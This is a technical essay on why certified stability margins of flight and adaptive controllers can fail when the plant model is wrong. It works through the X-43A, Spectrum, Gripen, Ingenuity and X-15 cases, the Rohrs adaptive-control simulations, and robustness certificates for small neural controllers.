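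There had been a warning in March 1999, when the Pegasus rocket carrying NASA's WIRE satellite made large excursions in roll, then in yaw and pitch, between Mach 0.9 and 1.2. It recovered above Mach 1.2 and reached the correct orbit. Engineers changed the autopilot and improved the models of the aerodynamics and the fin actuators, and the next Pegasus flights succeeded. Those flights all passed through Mach 1 at much lower dynamic pressure than the X-43A's booster did, so they were good evidence for the improved models only under those conditions.

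### From 8 dB to less than 2 dB

Before the X-43A flight, the linear model gave the roll loop a gain margin of 8 dB, meaning the loop gain could rise by a factor of 2.5 before the loop became unstable. The project required 6 dB, a factor of 2.0. After the accident, the Mishap Investigation Board recalculated the margin with corrected models and got less than 2 dB, a factor of less than 1.26.

The corrections had therefore cut the margin by more than half. The booster had begun with 2 dB more margin than required. If the design had only just met the requirement, an error of the same size in decibels would have made even the nominal loop unstable.

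Several mistakes contributed to the failure. The models misrepresented some of the electronic and mechanical parts of the fin actuators and underestimated how far the mechanism flexed under load. Engineers had made an error in transferring wind-tunnel data to the mathematical model and had misread other wind-tunnel results because they had too few of them. The model also left out changes that the thermal protection made to the vehicle's outer shape, and it contained smaller errors in the mass properties.

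The corrected nominal models did not reproduce the accident, because a loop with a margin just under 2 dB is still stable. The linear analysis and the full nonlinear simulation reproduced the booster's instability only when the investigators applied all the corrections and also varied the aerodynamic, actuator and control-system parameters within their uncertainties. The board examined 613 possible faults and found eleven that contributed and three that might have.

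Reproducing one flight with many adjustable parameters is limited evidence, because other models may fit as well. The investigators also had no wreckage, which lay under about 1,200 feet of water. But they based the corrections on new mechanical tests of the fin actuators and new wind-tunnel tests of a 6 per cent scale model, which makes their account stronger than a fit alone. How much each error contributed is not public. NASA (2003) withheld the two chapters with the detailed findings, citing export controls, proprietary information and pre-decisional material.

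The argument that classical and neural controllers differ in kind failed here at its third premise, that the proofs transfer to hardware. The board's findings give no sign that anyone made a mathematical mistake in deriving the 8 dB gain margin from the model. That margin guarantees stability for every plant that differs from the model only by a constant increase in gain of less than 2.5 times. The real loop diverged, so the booster was not one of those plants. Its gain may still have been less than 2.5 times the modelled value, because a more flexible actuator usually adds lag, and a gain margin does not cover more gain and more lag together.

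Engineers could also have discovered this before the flight by varying the model's parameters and watching the margin. The board lists insufficient variation of the aerodynamic, actuator and control system parameters as a major contributor to the loss. The engineers had assumed too narrow a range of error and centred it on the wrong model.

### Returning to a trajectory with data

The investigation took nine months and the return to flight another two years. Marshall and colleagues report that the largest changes were to the booster. The team removed about 3,400 pounds of propellant so that the booster could launch from 40,000 feet at about Mach 0.8 and still separate at Mach 7. This lowered the dynamic pressure near Mach 1, which reduced the loads on the fins. Grindle (2011), in *X-43A Final Flight Observations*, says the aim was to launch more like a standard Pegasus and benefit from its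 flight history.

Switching to the usual trajectory supported the coverage assumption better than a new autopilot could have, because it made the booster resemble a vehicle that had already flown many times. A more robust controller would have enlarged the set of plants for which stability was proved, with some loss of performance, but the team would still have had to guess whether the booster was in that set.

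The team also ran about a dozen more wind-tunnel tests of the booster, updated the aerodynamic and actuator models, and re-examined the autopilot. Engineers built independent simulations of the boost and separation phases, so that a mistake like the one in transferring the wind-tunnel data would show up as a disagreement between two programs. Outside specialists reviewed the work in each discipline.

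To prevent a second stall, engineers also added another motor to each fin actuator, which raised its torque from 1,800 to more than 3,000 foot-pounds. According to Peebles, this required new electronics, and in a cold test the actuator locked up when commanded to move the fin quickly. Engineers traced the fault to electrical noise and reduced the noise without fully understanding the failure. Repairs delayed the second flight by six months. Similar faults appeared before the third flight, and engineers then realized that the actuators on the second flight had the same flaw.

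On both flights, the loads stayed low enough that the original actuators could have handled them. The stronger actuators provided unneeded torque and added a way to lose the vehicle that no stability margin accounts for. The team's decision to use them was still reasonable at the time, because the old actuators had fallen short in some simulations with the new trajectory.

### How the Monte Carlo analysis worked

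Besides linear margins, the project relied on *Monte Carlo analysis*, in which a computer simulates the same mission many times with randomly chosen errors in the model. *The X-43A Six Degree of Freedom Monte Carlo Analysis* (Baumann, Bahm and colleagues) describes the analysis of the research aircraft's flight after it left the booster. A separate simulation covered the booster.

Specialists in each part of the model, such as aerodynamics or propulsion, first supplied a range for every uncertain quantity, based on measurement error, scatter in test data or engineering judgement. For instance, the rolling-moment coefficient could be wrong by 21 to 30 per cent either way, depending on the Mach number, and the roll damping by 75 per cent.

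For each run, the program drew a value for each of 286 quantities, usually treating all values in the range as equally likely, which puts more cases near the extremes than a bell curve would. A nonlinear simulation then flew the aircraft from separation to the sea. Engineers looked for oscillations, excessive accelerations and control surfaces at their limits, and traced these problems back to the quantities responsible.

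Baumann and colleagues stopped the final set before the second flight at 1,600 runs because the largest values of important quantities, such as normal acceleration, had levelled off. They chose about 20 demanding runs to repeat with the real flight computer in the loop and fewer than five to repeat with the real actuators as well. They also ran stress tests with the most influential errors set at or beyond their assumed limits.

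Random sampling readily finds common problems but can easily miss rare combinations. If the aircraft would go out of control only when five independent quantities were each in the worst tenth of their ranges, one run in 100,000 would meet that condition, and a set of 1,600 would miss it about 98 per cent of the time. The levelling-off is also weak evidence that the worst case was found. Going from 800 to 1,600 independent runs has only an even chance of producing a new maximum, whatever the distribution, so the results can level off while much worse cases remain unsampled. Calculating the structured singular value μ is a direct way to search for the worst combination, but it needs a linear model, and the stress tests were a partial substitute for it.

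The number of quantities is also a poor measure of how well the analysis covers the real aircraft. Of the 286 quantities, 105 described errors in the inertial sensors, which were a mature product; 17 described the aerodynamics of the aircraft in free flight; and only one scaled the performance of the scramjet, which nobody had flown.

### Outside the predicted range and still in control

The second X-43A flew on 27 March 2004 and reached Mach 6.83 under scramjet power. The third flew on 16 November 2004 and reached Mach 9.68. Both stayed under control from separation until the end of the descent, but went outside the range predicted by the Monte Carlo runs.

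On the second flight, opening the door in front of the engine pitched the nose up, although the nominal simulation and every Monte Carlo run had predicted that it would pitch down. The angle of attack left the predicted range for a few seconds as the engine stopped using its igniter. When the aircraft pulled up after the engine test, it oscillated gently at 0.65 Hz, which no run had shown. Late in the descent it banked about 30 degrees, and Baumann and colleagues could not establish why. Marshall and colleagues add that the aircraft took longer than predicted to settle at the angle of attack for the test, probably because of an error in the pitching moment that the uncertainty model did not include.

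Before the third flight, engineers widened the uncertainties in the engine model, and the aircraft's response to the engine door opening then fell within the predicted range. Its response to the igniter fell outside the range again, at the same step as before. After the engine test, the aircraft rocked up to 20 degrees either side of the commanded bank angle. Pressure readings indicated that air was flowing through the engine with its door closed, which no one had thought to model. The wings had to deflect further than in any simulated run until the aircraft slowed to about Mach 5.

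The real aircraft in these flights differed from every simulated one and still flew, so a controller can work even when the coverage assumption is false. Baumann and colleagues attribute this to their preflight analysis, which used wide ranges and stress tests. That is plausible, but they did not fly a less thoroughly tested controller for comparison, and they warn that an analysis with supposedly conservative ranges can create "a false sense of security".

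### Spectrum and the bending of the rocket

Isar Aerospace, a German start-up, lost its first Spectrum rocket off the coast of Norway on 30 March 2025. Davenport (2025), in *Isar Aerospace launches Spectrum, fails early in first stage flight*, reported that the rocket lost control around 18 seconds into the flight, which ended at 30 seconds. According to The Space Review's *Liftoff for European launch startups*, company executives said in September 2025 that they had not properly modelled how the rocket bends at lift-off.

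A long rocket flexes like a springy rod, and its sensors pick up the flexing along with the true rotation. The controller responds by swivelling the engines, which can pump more energy into the bending. Engineers often prevent this with a *notch filter*, which weakens signals near the bending frequency. Take a typical one,

N(s) = (s² + 0.1ω₀s + ω₀²) / (s² + ω₀s + ω₀²),

where ω₀ is the frequency at which the model puts the bending. At ω₀ the filter divides the signal by 10. If the loop gain at the bending resonance would be 5 without the filter, it is 0.5 with it, and the loop is safe whatever the phase. Now suppose the real rocket bends at a frequency 20 per cent higher. There the filter divides the signal by only 2.8, the loop gain is 1.8, and with an unfavourable phase the bending grows. The rigid-body gain and phase margins hardly change, so they give no warning.

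Isar has not published enough to show whether this happened. Behind the Black's *Isar outlines what caused the failure on the first launch* quotes Alexandre Dalloneau, the company's vice president of mission and launch operations, as saying "we were outside the environment that we expected". He also said that the control system needed tuning to counter the bending. Spectrum is a case of wrong dynamics in the model, but none of these accounts gives a stability margin or describes the preflight analysis, so it cannot be counted as the failure of a certified controller.

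Accounts of the cause also differ somewhat. NASASpaceflight (2026) reports that the investigation found a vent valve that opened unexpectedly 25 seconds into the flight, at the start of the pitch-over manoeuvre. Davenport reports that the vehicle lost control at 18 seconds, with the manoeuvre already under way. If that timing is right, the valve cannot have caused the loss of control. According to The Space Review, the executives treated the valve as a separate fault that would have mattered only if the flight had continued.

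A new rocket's first launch is also the first complete test of its model. Isar described its 2025 launch as a test flight and carried no customers' satellites on it. Spectrum reached orbit on 5 September 2026 with five small satellites aboard, according to DLR's *First orbital flight of the SPECTRUM commercial launch vehicle from Germany* (2026).

### Gripen and the speed of its control surfaces

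The Swedish JAS 39 Gripen fighter is aerodynamically unstable and depends on its flight computers to stay in the air. One crashed on landing in 1989 after the pilot and the flight control system had come to oppose each other, according to Aeroseum's *The Gripen*. Another crashed at Långholmen in Stockholm on 8 August 1993, and Statens haverikommission's *Rapport ML 1993:3* (1993) covers the investigation. Several later papers on flight control link the 1993 crash to limits on how fast the control surfaces could move, though at least one calls the link only possible.

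Rundqwist, Stahl-Gunnarsson and Enhagen, who work for the aircraft's manufacturer, Saab, state in *Rate limiters with phase compensation in JAS 39 Gripen* (1997) that the flight control system typically provides a phase margin of 45°, the customary requirement. Software limits how fast the commands can change, to keep the hydraulics from reaching their own limit. But when the software limiter saturates, it delays the signal just as slow hydraulics would, and they report that this delay drastically reduces the stability margins.

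When the aircraft responds late, a pilot tends to move the stick further and faster, which saturates the limiter more deeply and adds more delay. The pilot is then part of the feedback loop, but calculations that cover only the aircraft and its computers leave out the pilot's reaction time. Engineers call the result a *pilot-induced oscillation*.

Saab's remedy was to compensate for the lost phase. *Phase compensation of rate limiters in unstable aircraft* (Rundqwist and Ståhl-Gunnarsson, 1996) also describes this remedy. When an ordinary limiter falls behind the command, it keeps moving in the same direction until it meets the command, even if the command has already reversed. A phase-compensated limiter reverses at about the same time as the command. It still moves no faster than the limit, but it pushes the wrong way for less of each cycle.

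The 45° figure comes from papers published after both crashes, so it does not establish what margin the lost aircraft had. Problems with the control system were known before the crashes. *Positivt innehåll* (1994), a summary of a parliamentary commission's findings published in the Swedish air force magazine FV-Nytt, records the commission's view that the government should have informed parliament more clearly about such problems in the years before the 1989 crash.

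### A timing error on Mars

Margins have also saved vehicles from errors that their designers did not foresee in detail, as on the sixth Mars flight of NASA's helicopter Ingenuity, on 22 May 2021. Ingenuity navigated partly by comparing successive time-stamped photographs of the ground. About 54 seconds into the flight, the system lost one photograph, and every later one had the wrong time stamp. The software therefore kept correcting the helicopter's estimated motion for the wrong moment, and the helicopter tilted back and forth by more than 20 degrees.

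It landed safely within about 5 metres of its target. Håvard Grip, its chief pilot at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, wrote a few days later that the designers had given the controller ample margin for errors, including timing errors, and that this margin saved the flight. He also credited a decision to ignore the camera during the last part of the descent, which ended the oscillation before touchdown.

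The camera took 30 photographs a second, so losing one shifted the time stamps by about 33 milliseconds. A plain delay of that length reduces a loop's phase by 12° at 1 Hz and 24° at 2 Hz, which a 45° phase margin would absorb. The real effect was more complicated because the gyroscopes and accelerometers still had the right times. Grip was explaining the success of a vehicle he helped build, and nobody flew the same error with a smaller margin. But the mechanism he describes is specific, and engineers ask for phase margin to guard against it.

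### Why failures alone cannot give a failure rate

Neither the X-43A, Spectrum and Gripen crashes nor the record of safe flights is enough to show how often stability proofs fail on real vehicles. Estimating that rate requires counting both the control loops that failed and those that could have failed but didn't.

A control loop with a valid certificate can go unstable only if some assumption about the hardware was false. Investigators will therefore trace practically every such failure to a wrong model, regardless of how often wrong models cause failures.

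A record of failures alone can make a wrong model look more dangerous than it is, because it omits the loops that had wrong models and stayed stable. In an invented example, 3,000 of 10,000 certified loops control a plant outside the assumed set, and 1 per cent of those 3,000 go unstable. The failure record then contains 30 cases, all with wrong models, although 99 per cent of the loops with wrong models worked. In the known near misses, too, the model was wrong but the loop stayed stable. The yaw loop of Mansur and colleagues' helicopter fell further short of its predicted gain margin than the corrected nominal model of the X-43A booster did, but its predicted margin was larger and it stayed stable.

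Failures also lead people to look for errors they would otherwise never find. If investigators searched a booster that had reached its target as the X-43A board searched its failed one, they would probably find wrong coefficients there too, but few organizations pay for such a search. The WIRE flight prompted one only because the rocket had visibly swung about.

The published cases are unrepresentative in other ways. Research vehicles fly in conditions where models are poorest, and they carry instruments that let investigators reconstruct what happened. Examples are the X-43A and the X-15, whose adaptive control system played a part in a fatal crash in 1967. NASA publishes its findings, though it withholds some chapters, while a private company may give only a few sentences at a briefing. When a factory controller starts to oscillate, engineers may change its gain without writing a report.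 Some of these effects make failure look more common than it is and others make it look rarer, and there is no good way to tell how far they cancel.

Even with a proper count, a few flights give only a rough estimate of the failure rate. One loss in three X-43A boosts is consistent, at 95 per cent confidence, with a true failure rate anywhere from 0.8 to 91 per cent, and the successful boosts used changed hardware and a different trajectory. Showing with the same confidence that a vehicle loses control on fewer than one flight in 1,000 takes about 3,000 flights without a failure, all under comparable conditions. Airliners and disk drives can supply that many trials, but a disk-drive record does not show how well engineers can model a new rocket.

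Comparing predicted with measured margins would be more informative than counting crashes, because every measured loop provides data whether or not anything went wrong. The helicopter tests and the X-29 programme both produced such comparisons. With a few hundred of them, from vehicles chosen before anyone knew how they would fly, engineers could estimate how often model error reduces the margin by more than the customary 6 dB.

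## Adaptive controllers whose stability proofs failed under unmodeled dynamics

In a simulation, the engineer specifies both the plant and the model used to design its controller, so anyone can check which assumption of a proof was false and what effect that had. After a crash, investigators can only estimate how the real vehicle differed from its model. The best-known simulated case involves *adaptive controllers*, which change their own gains while they run. Around 1980, several groups proved such controllers stable for a very large class of unknown plants, solving a problem open for almost two decades. Researchers at MIT and the University of Illinois soon found that the same controllers could become unstable if the plant contained a small lag that the proofs left out.

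### How the controller tunes itself

In *model-reference adaptive control*, the designer chooses a *reference model*, a simple system that responds to commands the way the plant should. The controller compares the plant's output with the reference model's and keeps adjusting its gains to remove the difference.

Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1985), in *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*, use about the simplest possible case. (One of the colleagues is Gunter Stein, who later analysed the X-29.) The designer takes the plant to be 2/(s + 1), which means y′ = −y + 2u, and wants it to behave like 3/(s + 3). The control law is

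u = −Ky + Hr,

where r is the command. With K = 1 and H = 1.5 the match is exact. But the designer is supposed not to know the plant's coefficients and so cannot calculate these gains. The controller starts from a guess and follows the rule

K′ = ey, H′ = −er,

where e is the plant's output minus the reference model's. If the output is too high while the command is positive, for example, H falls.

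The stability proof takes only a few lines. Write p = K − 1 and q = H − 1.5 for the errors in the two gains. Subtracting the reference model from the plant gives

e′ = −3e − 2py + 2qr.

Now consider the quantity V = ½e² + p² + q², which is zero only when the output and both gains are right. Its rate of change is

V′ = −3e² − 2pey + 2qer + 2pey − 2qer = −3e².

The adaptation rule cancels the four middle terms, so V never increases. The gains therefore stay bounded, and the error goes to zero for any bounded command. This holds from any starting point, so theorists call the result *global* stability. With small changes, the same calculation works for every first-order plant with a positive gain, including unstable ones.

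### What the proofs assumed

The general proofs cover plants of higher order, and they share three assumptions. The designer must know the plant's *relative degree*, which is its number of poles minus its number of zeros. The designer must also know an upper limit on the number of poles, and there must be no disturbance. (For the gains to settle at their correct values, the command must also vary enough.)

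The relative degree matters because the terms in the example cancel only because a change in either gain acts immediately on e′. If there were a lag between the gain and its effect, they would not cancel completely.

The small gain theorem gives another way to understand this. Rohrs and colleagues proved that the adaptation rule, treated as a block in the loop, has infinite gain. The rule multiplies the error by a signal, integrates the product and multiplies the result by the signal again. If the error and the signal contain sine waves of the same frequency, the output grows for as long as the sine waves last. The small gain theorem therefore can't be used to prove that the loop is stable. The stability proofs instead require the rest of the loop to shift the phase of a sine wave by no more than 90° at any frequency, but models of physical systems are least accurate about phase at high frequencies.

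In *Robustness of Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*, Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1982) object that real plants always contain high-frequency dynamics and small delays, so the number of poles has no upper limit. They add that nobody can isolate a plant from every disturbance, such as hum from the electricity supply.

### The simulated plant

To test the proof outside its assumptions, Rohrs and colleagues kept the controller and multiplied the plant by a factor that the designer does not know about:

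y = [2/(s + 1)] · [229/(s² + 30s + 229)] u.

The extra factor is heavily damped and much faster than the plant, and it leaves constant signals unchanged, so an engineer would probably leave it out of a model. But it raises the relative degree from one to three and makes the plant's phase lag pass 180° at 16.1 radians per second.

A fixed controller copes with it easily. With a constant feedback gain K, the closed-loop poles are the roots of

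s³ + 31s² + 259s + 229 + 458K = 0,

and the loop is stable as long as 31 × 259 exceeds 229 + 458K, or K is below about 17. The simulations start at K = 0.65 and H = 1.14. If adaptation were off, the feedback gain could rise by a factor of 26, or about 28 dB, before the loop became unstable.

With adaptation on, the results were as follows. The disturbance is added to the measured output.

| Command | Disturbance | Result |
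|---|---|---|
| 0.3 + 1.85 sin 16.1t | none | unstable |
| 0.3 + 2.0 sin 8t | none | no instability in the 20 seconds plotted |
| 2 | 0.5 sin 16.1t | unstable |
| 2 | 0.5 sin 8t | output settles, K drifts, then unstable |
| 0 | constant, 3 | output settles, K drifts, then unstable |

### Instability through phase

The two runs at 16.1 radians per second failed because of the infinite gain. When the error and either the command or the output contain sine waves of the same frequency, the adaptation rule amplifies that frequency with a gain that rises in proportion to time. At 16.1 radians per second, the rest of the loop delays the signal by half a cycle, so the feedback reinforces it. The rest of the loop passes only about 6 per cent of the signal, so the effect is small at first. Once the adaptation rule's gain reaches about 16, the total gain around the loop exceeds 1 and the oscillation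 grows very quickly.

When this happened, the gains were still well inside the range in which a fixed controller would have been stable, so a designer comparing K with the limit of 17 would have had no warning.

In an earlier version of the paper with the same title, Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1983) note that the lag is only 133° at 8 radians per second. The returning signal therefore does not reinforce itself in this way, which explains the one run without instability, though 20 seconds is too short to rule out a slower failure. Rohrs and colleagues call their argument heuristic and base it on the simulations.

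### Instability through drift

The runs with a disturbance away from 16.1 radians per second failed differently, and the one with a constant disturbance shows how. The command is zero, so the reference model's output is zero and the error is simply the measured output. Feedback reduces the disturbance of 3 to

e = 3/(1 + 2K),

but never to zero. The adaptation rule is K′ = ey, and here y is the measured output, so K′ = e². That is always positive. The gain rises for as long as the disturbance lasts, although the output looks almost steady. Solving the equation from K = 0.65 gives about 800 seconds for K to reach 17, and the simulated loop did go unstable within the 1,120 seconds plotted.

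A sinusoidal disturbance has the same effect. The error may average nearly zero, but the measured output contains the same sine wave as the error, and a sine wave multiplied by itself has a positive average. K therefore rises slowly at any frequency, and adaptation can use up all 28 dB of the fixed loop's margin.

How much drift a plant can tolerate depends on the dynamics the designer left out. In another run, Rohrs and colleagues replaced the extra factor with a less damped one, 100/(s² + 8s + 100), and cut the disturbance to 0.1 sin 8t. The drift was slower, but the loop failed after a similar time, because with this factor the loop is stable only for fixed gains up to about 4.4.

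Rohrs and colleagues stress that the loop fails however small the disturbance is, if it lasts long enough. This is true of the equations, but the time to failure is inversely proportional to the square of the disturbance. With a constant disturbance of 0.000003 instead of 3, failure would take about 25 million years. *Adaptive Control in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* (Rohrs, 1982), the doctoral thesis behind the paper, listed runs with disturbances of that size. In the 1983 version, Rohrs and colleagues thank Bernie Cyr and Petar Kokotovic for finding errors in the earlier simulations, and the disturbances range from 0.1 to 3. The corrected simulations still show the mechanism, but the original results had made it look far more urgent.

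### Åström's reply

Karl Johan Åström, a leading figure in adaptive control, published a commentary alongside the 1985 paper. He accepted the simulations but thought infinite gain did not fully explain the problem. In his view, the controller was estimating two numbers from data that could determine only one.

With a constant command, the plant's average output is correct whenever H = K + ½. The correct pair (K, H) = (1, 1.5) satisfies this, but so do (5, 5.5) and (20, 20.5). The data can't distinguish between these pairs, so a small disturbance can push the gains along this line until K is too large. A sinusoidal command determines both gains, and Åström argued that it removes the problem if its frequency is low enough and its amplitude is large enough to outweigh noise and high-frequency signals.

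Åström also conceded that an engineer often cannot choose the command. In that case, the controller can monitor how informative its signals are and, when they are poor, either add a small test signal or stop adapting. He summarized this as "don't fit a model to bad data" and said that several practical adaptive systems already did something similar.

Rohrs and colleagues pointed out that an informative command signal does not by itself keep an adaptive loop stable. The sine wave at 16.1 radians per second that destabilized their loop counts as informative by the usual mathematical measure. The command has to be rich in low frequencies, where the model is good, and they warned that even then the loop may tolerate only an extremely small amount of model error. In 1983 they wrote that existing adaptive algorithms could not be serious practical alternatives to other methods, but by 1985 they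 would consider them where a known stable backup controller or another safety net was available.

### Changing the adaptation rule

Theorists also changed the adaptation rule, mainly in three ways. A *dead zone* switches adaptation off while the error is small enough that the disturbance alone could have caused it. *Leakage* continually pulls the gains back towards zero. *Projection* stops the gains at a boundary the designer sets in advance.

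The dead zone and the projection boundary each require a number from the designer. If the designer of Rohrs's loop knows that the disturbance never exceeds 0.5, they might set the dead zone to 0.5. At 8 radians per second, however, the feedback initially amplifies the disturbance by 10 per cent, so the error leaves the dead zone on every cycle and K still drifts. By a rough calculation, the drift stops near K = 7.7, where the feedback no longer amplifies the disturbance. The loop is stable there, but its gain margin has fallen from 28 dB to 7 dB. The loop becomes unstable above K = 17 with the first extra factor and above K = 4.4 with the second, so a projection boundary at K = 5 would prevent drift to instability only with the first. To place the boundary safely, the designer needs to know something about the dynamics that the model omits.

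Ioannou and Kokotovic (1982), in *Singular Perturbations and Robust Redesign of Adaptive Control*, worked out what leakage can and cannot do. They began with a plant that has neither a command nor a disturbance:

y′ = 4y + 2z − u, μz′ = −z + u.

The small number μ is the time constant of the unmodeled dynamics. When μ = 0, z = u and the plant is y′ = 4y + u. The controller is u = −Ky with K′ = γy², so the gain K can only rise. A fixed K stabilizes the real plant if it lies between 4 and 1/μ − 4. For μ = 0.05, the upper limit is 16.

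With γ = 5, the controller brought y to zero when the loop started from K = 3 and y = 1, but y grew without limit when it started at 2.4. The loop also failed from the first starting point when Ioannou and Kokotovic raised μ to 0.07 or raised γ to 30 to speed up adaptation. Stability was no longer global, but they proved that a region of safe starting points remains and expands to cover every starting point as μ approaches zero. The old theorem is therefore a reasonable guide when the neglected dynamics are fast enough.

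When there is a command to follow, even that guarantee needs leakage, which changes the rule to K′ = −σK + γey. In one simulation with μ = 0.05 and the command 3 sin 10t, the error grew without limit for σ = 0, 0.02 and 0.06 but stayed bounded for σ = 0.08. Leakage did not help when the initial error was too large, and the proof excludes commands that are too strong or too fast. When the model is right, the original rule leaves no tracking error, but leakage leaves one roughly proportional to √σ because it pulls K towards zero.

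### A proof that admits unmodeled dynamics

In *Trustable Autonomous Systems Using Adaptive Control* (2011), Matsutani, Annaswamy and colleagues used projection to prove a stronger theorem, that an adaptive loop with unmodeled dynamics can stay bounded from any initial plant state. Their argument reverses the usual order by bounding the gains first. Projection keeps the gains inside the boundary whatever the error does, so the loop is a linear system with bounded, time-varying gains. They then show that its signals stay bounded too.

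The new assumptions are more realistic than the old ones, but there are more of them. The controller must measure every state of the modeled plant. The designer must know a boundary that contains the ideal gains, and the unmodeled dynamics must be stable and satisfy an inequality, for which it is enough that

4 β_m β_η θ_max λ_max < 1.

Here β_η measures the unmodeled dynamics and is small if they are weak or die away quickly. β_m is a similar measure for the reference model, θ_max is the boundary on the feedback gains, and λ_max is the largest value the plant's unknown input gain can take. A wider boundary allows for more uncertainty about the plant, but the unmodeled dynamics must then be smaller. The theorem guarantees that the signals stay bounded, but not that the error vanishes.

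Matsutani and colleagues' theorem does not cover Rohrs's example. The theorem treats the unmodeled dynamics as a signal added to the command, so fast commands still reach the plant directly, but in Rohrs's example the unmodeled factor 229/(s² + 30s + 229) blocks them. Matsutani and colleagues acknowledge that, for a delay at the plant's input, their condition essentially requires the plant to be stable without control, which rules out an aircraft like the X-29.

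Someone still has to show that a particular machine satisfies the inequality. This is the coverage assumption again, but engineers can at least test this form of it against data, whereas the assumption that the plant has no unmodeled dynamics is always false.

### The X-15 accident

The adaptive controller in the fatal X-15 accident of 15 November 1967 predates these theorems and had no such proof. *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*, by Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky, describes how it raised its gains until it detected oscillation in a chosen frequency band, then lowered them. According to Barshi, Statler and Orr, in *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*, the accident began when arcing in an experiment that nobody had tested for the flight environment disturbed the aircraft's electrical system for nearly three minutes. The aircraft yawed off course and entered a spin near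 Mach 5. It came out of the spin, but seven seconds later the adaptive system went into a limit cycle that drove the control surfaces back and forth at their maximum rate, and the loads broke up the aircraft. Barshi and colleagues also name the cockpit display, the pilot's workload and ground control's failure to abort as factors, and think that switching off the adaptive system would probably have prevented the limit cycle. Dydek and colleagues reproduced many of the events in a simulation by assuming that one control surface lost 80 per cent of its effectiveness. They had no flight recordings, and their simulated aircraft never recovered from the spin, so their claim that a modern adaptive controller would have flown every X-15 mission safely is weakly supported.

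### Does a fixed controller have the same problem?

The Rohrs simulations are consistent with the 1980 stability theorems. The Lyapunov function V decreases for every plant that meets the theorems' assumptions, but the simulated plant does not meet them. Similarly, the 8 dB gain margin of the X-43A booster was correct for a model that did not match the vehicle.

A fixed controller can rest on the same false premise. In the model 2/(s + 1), the loop is stable for every positive fixed gain K, so the designer would compute an infinite gain margin, but the real limit is 17. This calculation is as wrong about the plant as the adaptive proof was, but a fixed gain of 0.65 stays at 0.65, so the loop remains stable with a smaller margin than the designer computed. Adaptation moved the gain towards values at which the model wrongly predicts stability.

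Another advantage of fixed linear controllers is that their stability does not depend on the command or disturbances, so even a hum that lasts for years cannot destabilize them. A designer can also certify them against high-frequency error from the start. By the small gain test, the loop with K = 0.65 tolerates any stable relative error of up to 177 per cent at every frequency. The extra factor that Rohrs and colleagues used never causes an error above 116 per cent, so that certificate would have covered the simulated plant even if its designer did not know about the factor. The adaptive proof had no similar error margin that a designer could enlarge, because it required the phase to stay within 90° at all frequencies, and even a very fast extra lag violates that condition at some frequency.

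The adaptive controller has the advantage if the error is instead in the plant's slow behaviour. Suppose the plant is really 2/(s − 3), with no other dynamics. The fixed gain of 0.65 leaves a pole at +1.7, so the loop is unstable, whereas the adaptive controller is provably stable because this plant belongs to the class covered by its stability theorem. Fixing the gain, or the weights of a neural policy, prevents drift but also prevents the controller from correcting model errors that adaptation could have corrected.

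## Robustness certificates for neural controllers

Most neural policies have no proof of robustness. Training maximizes a reward, and an ordinary reward does not measure how wrong the plant model can be before the loop fails. But researchers can now prove robustness for some small networks, and these proofs cover every plant in a stated uncertainty set, as classical ones do. Premise 2 in the argument for a difference in kind, that neural policies have no such proofs, is therefore true of most neural policies but not all.

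### Margins after training for reward alone

In Doyle's LQG example, the best controller for a model tolerates almost no error in that model. Venkataraman and Seiler (2018), in *Recovering Robustness in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, gave the same problem to a learning algorithm, with the negative of the LQG cost as its reward. The policy was a linear filter with four adjustable parameters, not a neural network, so they could compute its classical margins. They calculated the reward and its gradient exactly, giving the values that estimates from simulated runs would approach with unlimited data.

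The best policy found from 30,000 random starting points came within 8.3 per cent of the lowest possible cost. Its loop is stable only if the plant's gain is between 0.963 and 1.011 times the modelled value, and its phase margin is 0.33°. The exact LQG controller is even less robust, with a phase margin of 0.07° and a tolerance for gain increases of only 0.07 per cent. Longer training would therefore have made the policy more fragile as it approached the optimum.

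Policies with similar rewards can also have very different margins. Venkataraman and Seiler repeated the training 25 times for their other example, a body with a lightly damped bending mode. The resulting costs were all between 0.0075 and 0.0085, but according to their disk margins, some policies could tolerate a gain increase of only 1.3 per cent and others 31 per cent.

Their remedy is to multiply the plant's input during training by a random factor between 1 − b and 1 + b. Raising b from 0 to 0.4 widened the disk margin in both examples but somewhat reduced performance. Using stronger random disturbances instead shrinks the margins in Doyle's example. Engineers call training on randomly varied plants *domain randomization* and often use it for policies that will run on hardware. It makes robustness more likely but, like the X-43A's Monte Carlo analysis, only samples the possible errors.

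### Treating each neuron as a bounded error

A trained network consists of fixed multiplications and additions joined to many copies of a simple nonlinear function, the *activation*. Calafiore and El Ghaoui (2026), in *Implicit Neural Networks as Static Controllers*, write such a controller as

η = φ(Wη + Uy), u = Ky + Vη,

where y is the measurement, u the command, η the list of neuron outputs and φ the activation. The matrices W, U, K and V hold the trained weights. If an unknown error Δ took the place of φ, this would be the usual description of an uncertain linear system, so methods for bounding the effect of Δ also work on neurons.

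A common activation is the *ReLU*, max(0, z), which passes positive inputs and blocks negative ones. Its output η always lies between 0 and its input z, so

η(z − η) ≥ 0.

This is a *quadratic constraint*. Smoother activations satisfy similar constraints, which are tighter when the input range is limited. For inputs between −2 and 2, for example, the ratio of tanh(z) to z is between 0.48 and 1.

To prove stability, the engineer looks for a Lyapunov function V(x) = xᵀPx, which is positive everywhere except at the target state, and for non-negative numbers λᵢ, one per neuron, such that

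V(x⁺) − ρ²V(x) + Σ λᵢηᵢ(zᵢ − ηᵢ) ≤ 0 for all x and η.

Here x⁺ is the next state and ρ is a number below 1. For the real network the sum is never negative, so V(x⁺) is at most ρ²V(x) and the state decays to zero. With a linear plant, the left side is a quadratic form in x and η, and the inequality requires a certain matrix to have no positive eigenvalue. The entries of that matrix depend linearly on P and the λᵢ, so the condition is a *linear matrix inequality*, which standard software solves efficiently. The same calculation can include error in the plant model. If the error signal w is never more than a quarter of the size of the signal v, then 0.0625v² − w² ≥ 0, and this constraint gets its own multiplier.

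The certificate applies to the finished network, regardless of how it was trained. It is conservative because the proof covers every function that satisfies the constraints, not just the actual activation. For a two-neuron controller of the plant x⁺ = 1.2x + u, Calafiore and El Ghaoui's inequality guarantees a discounted cost of at most 1.3006x₀², where x₀ is the starting state. The exact cost is 1.0744x₀², so the guarantee is 21 per cent too high. This network also reduces to the linear law u = −1.2174x.

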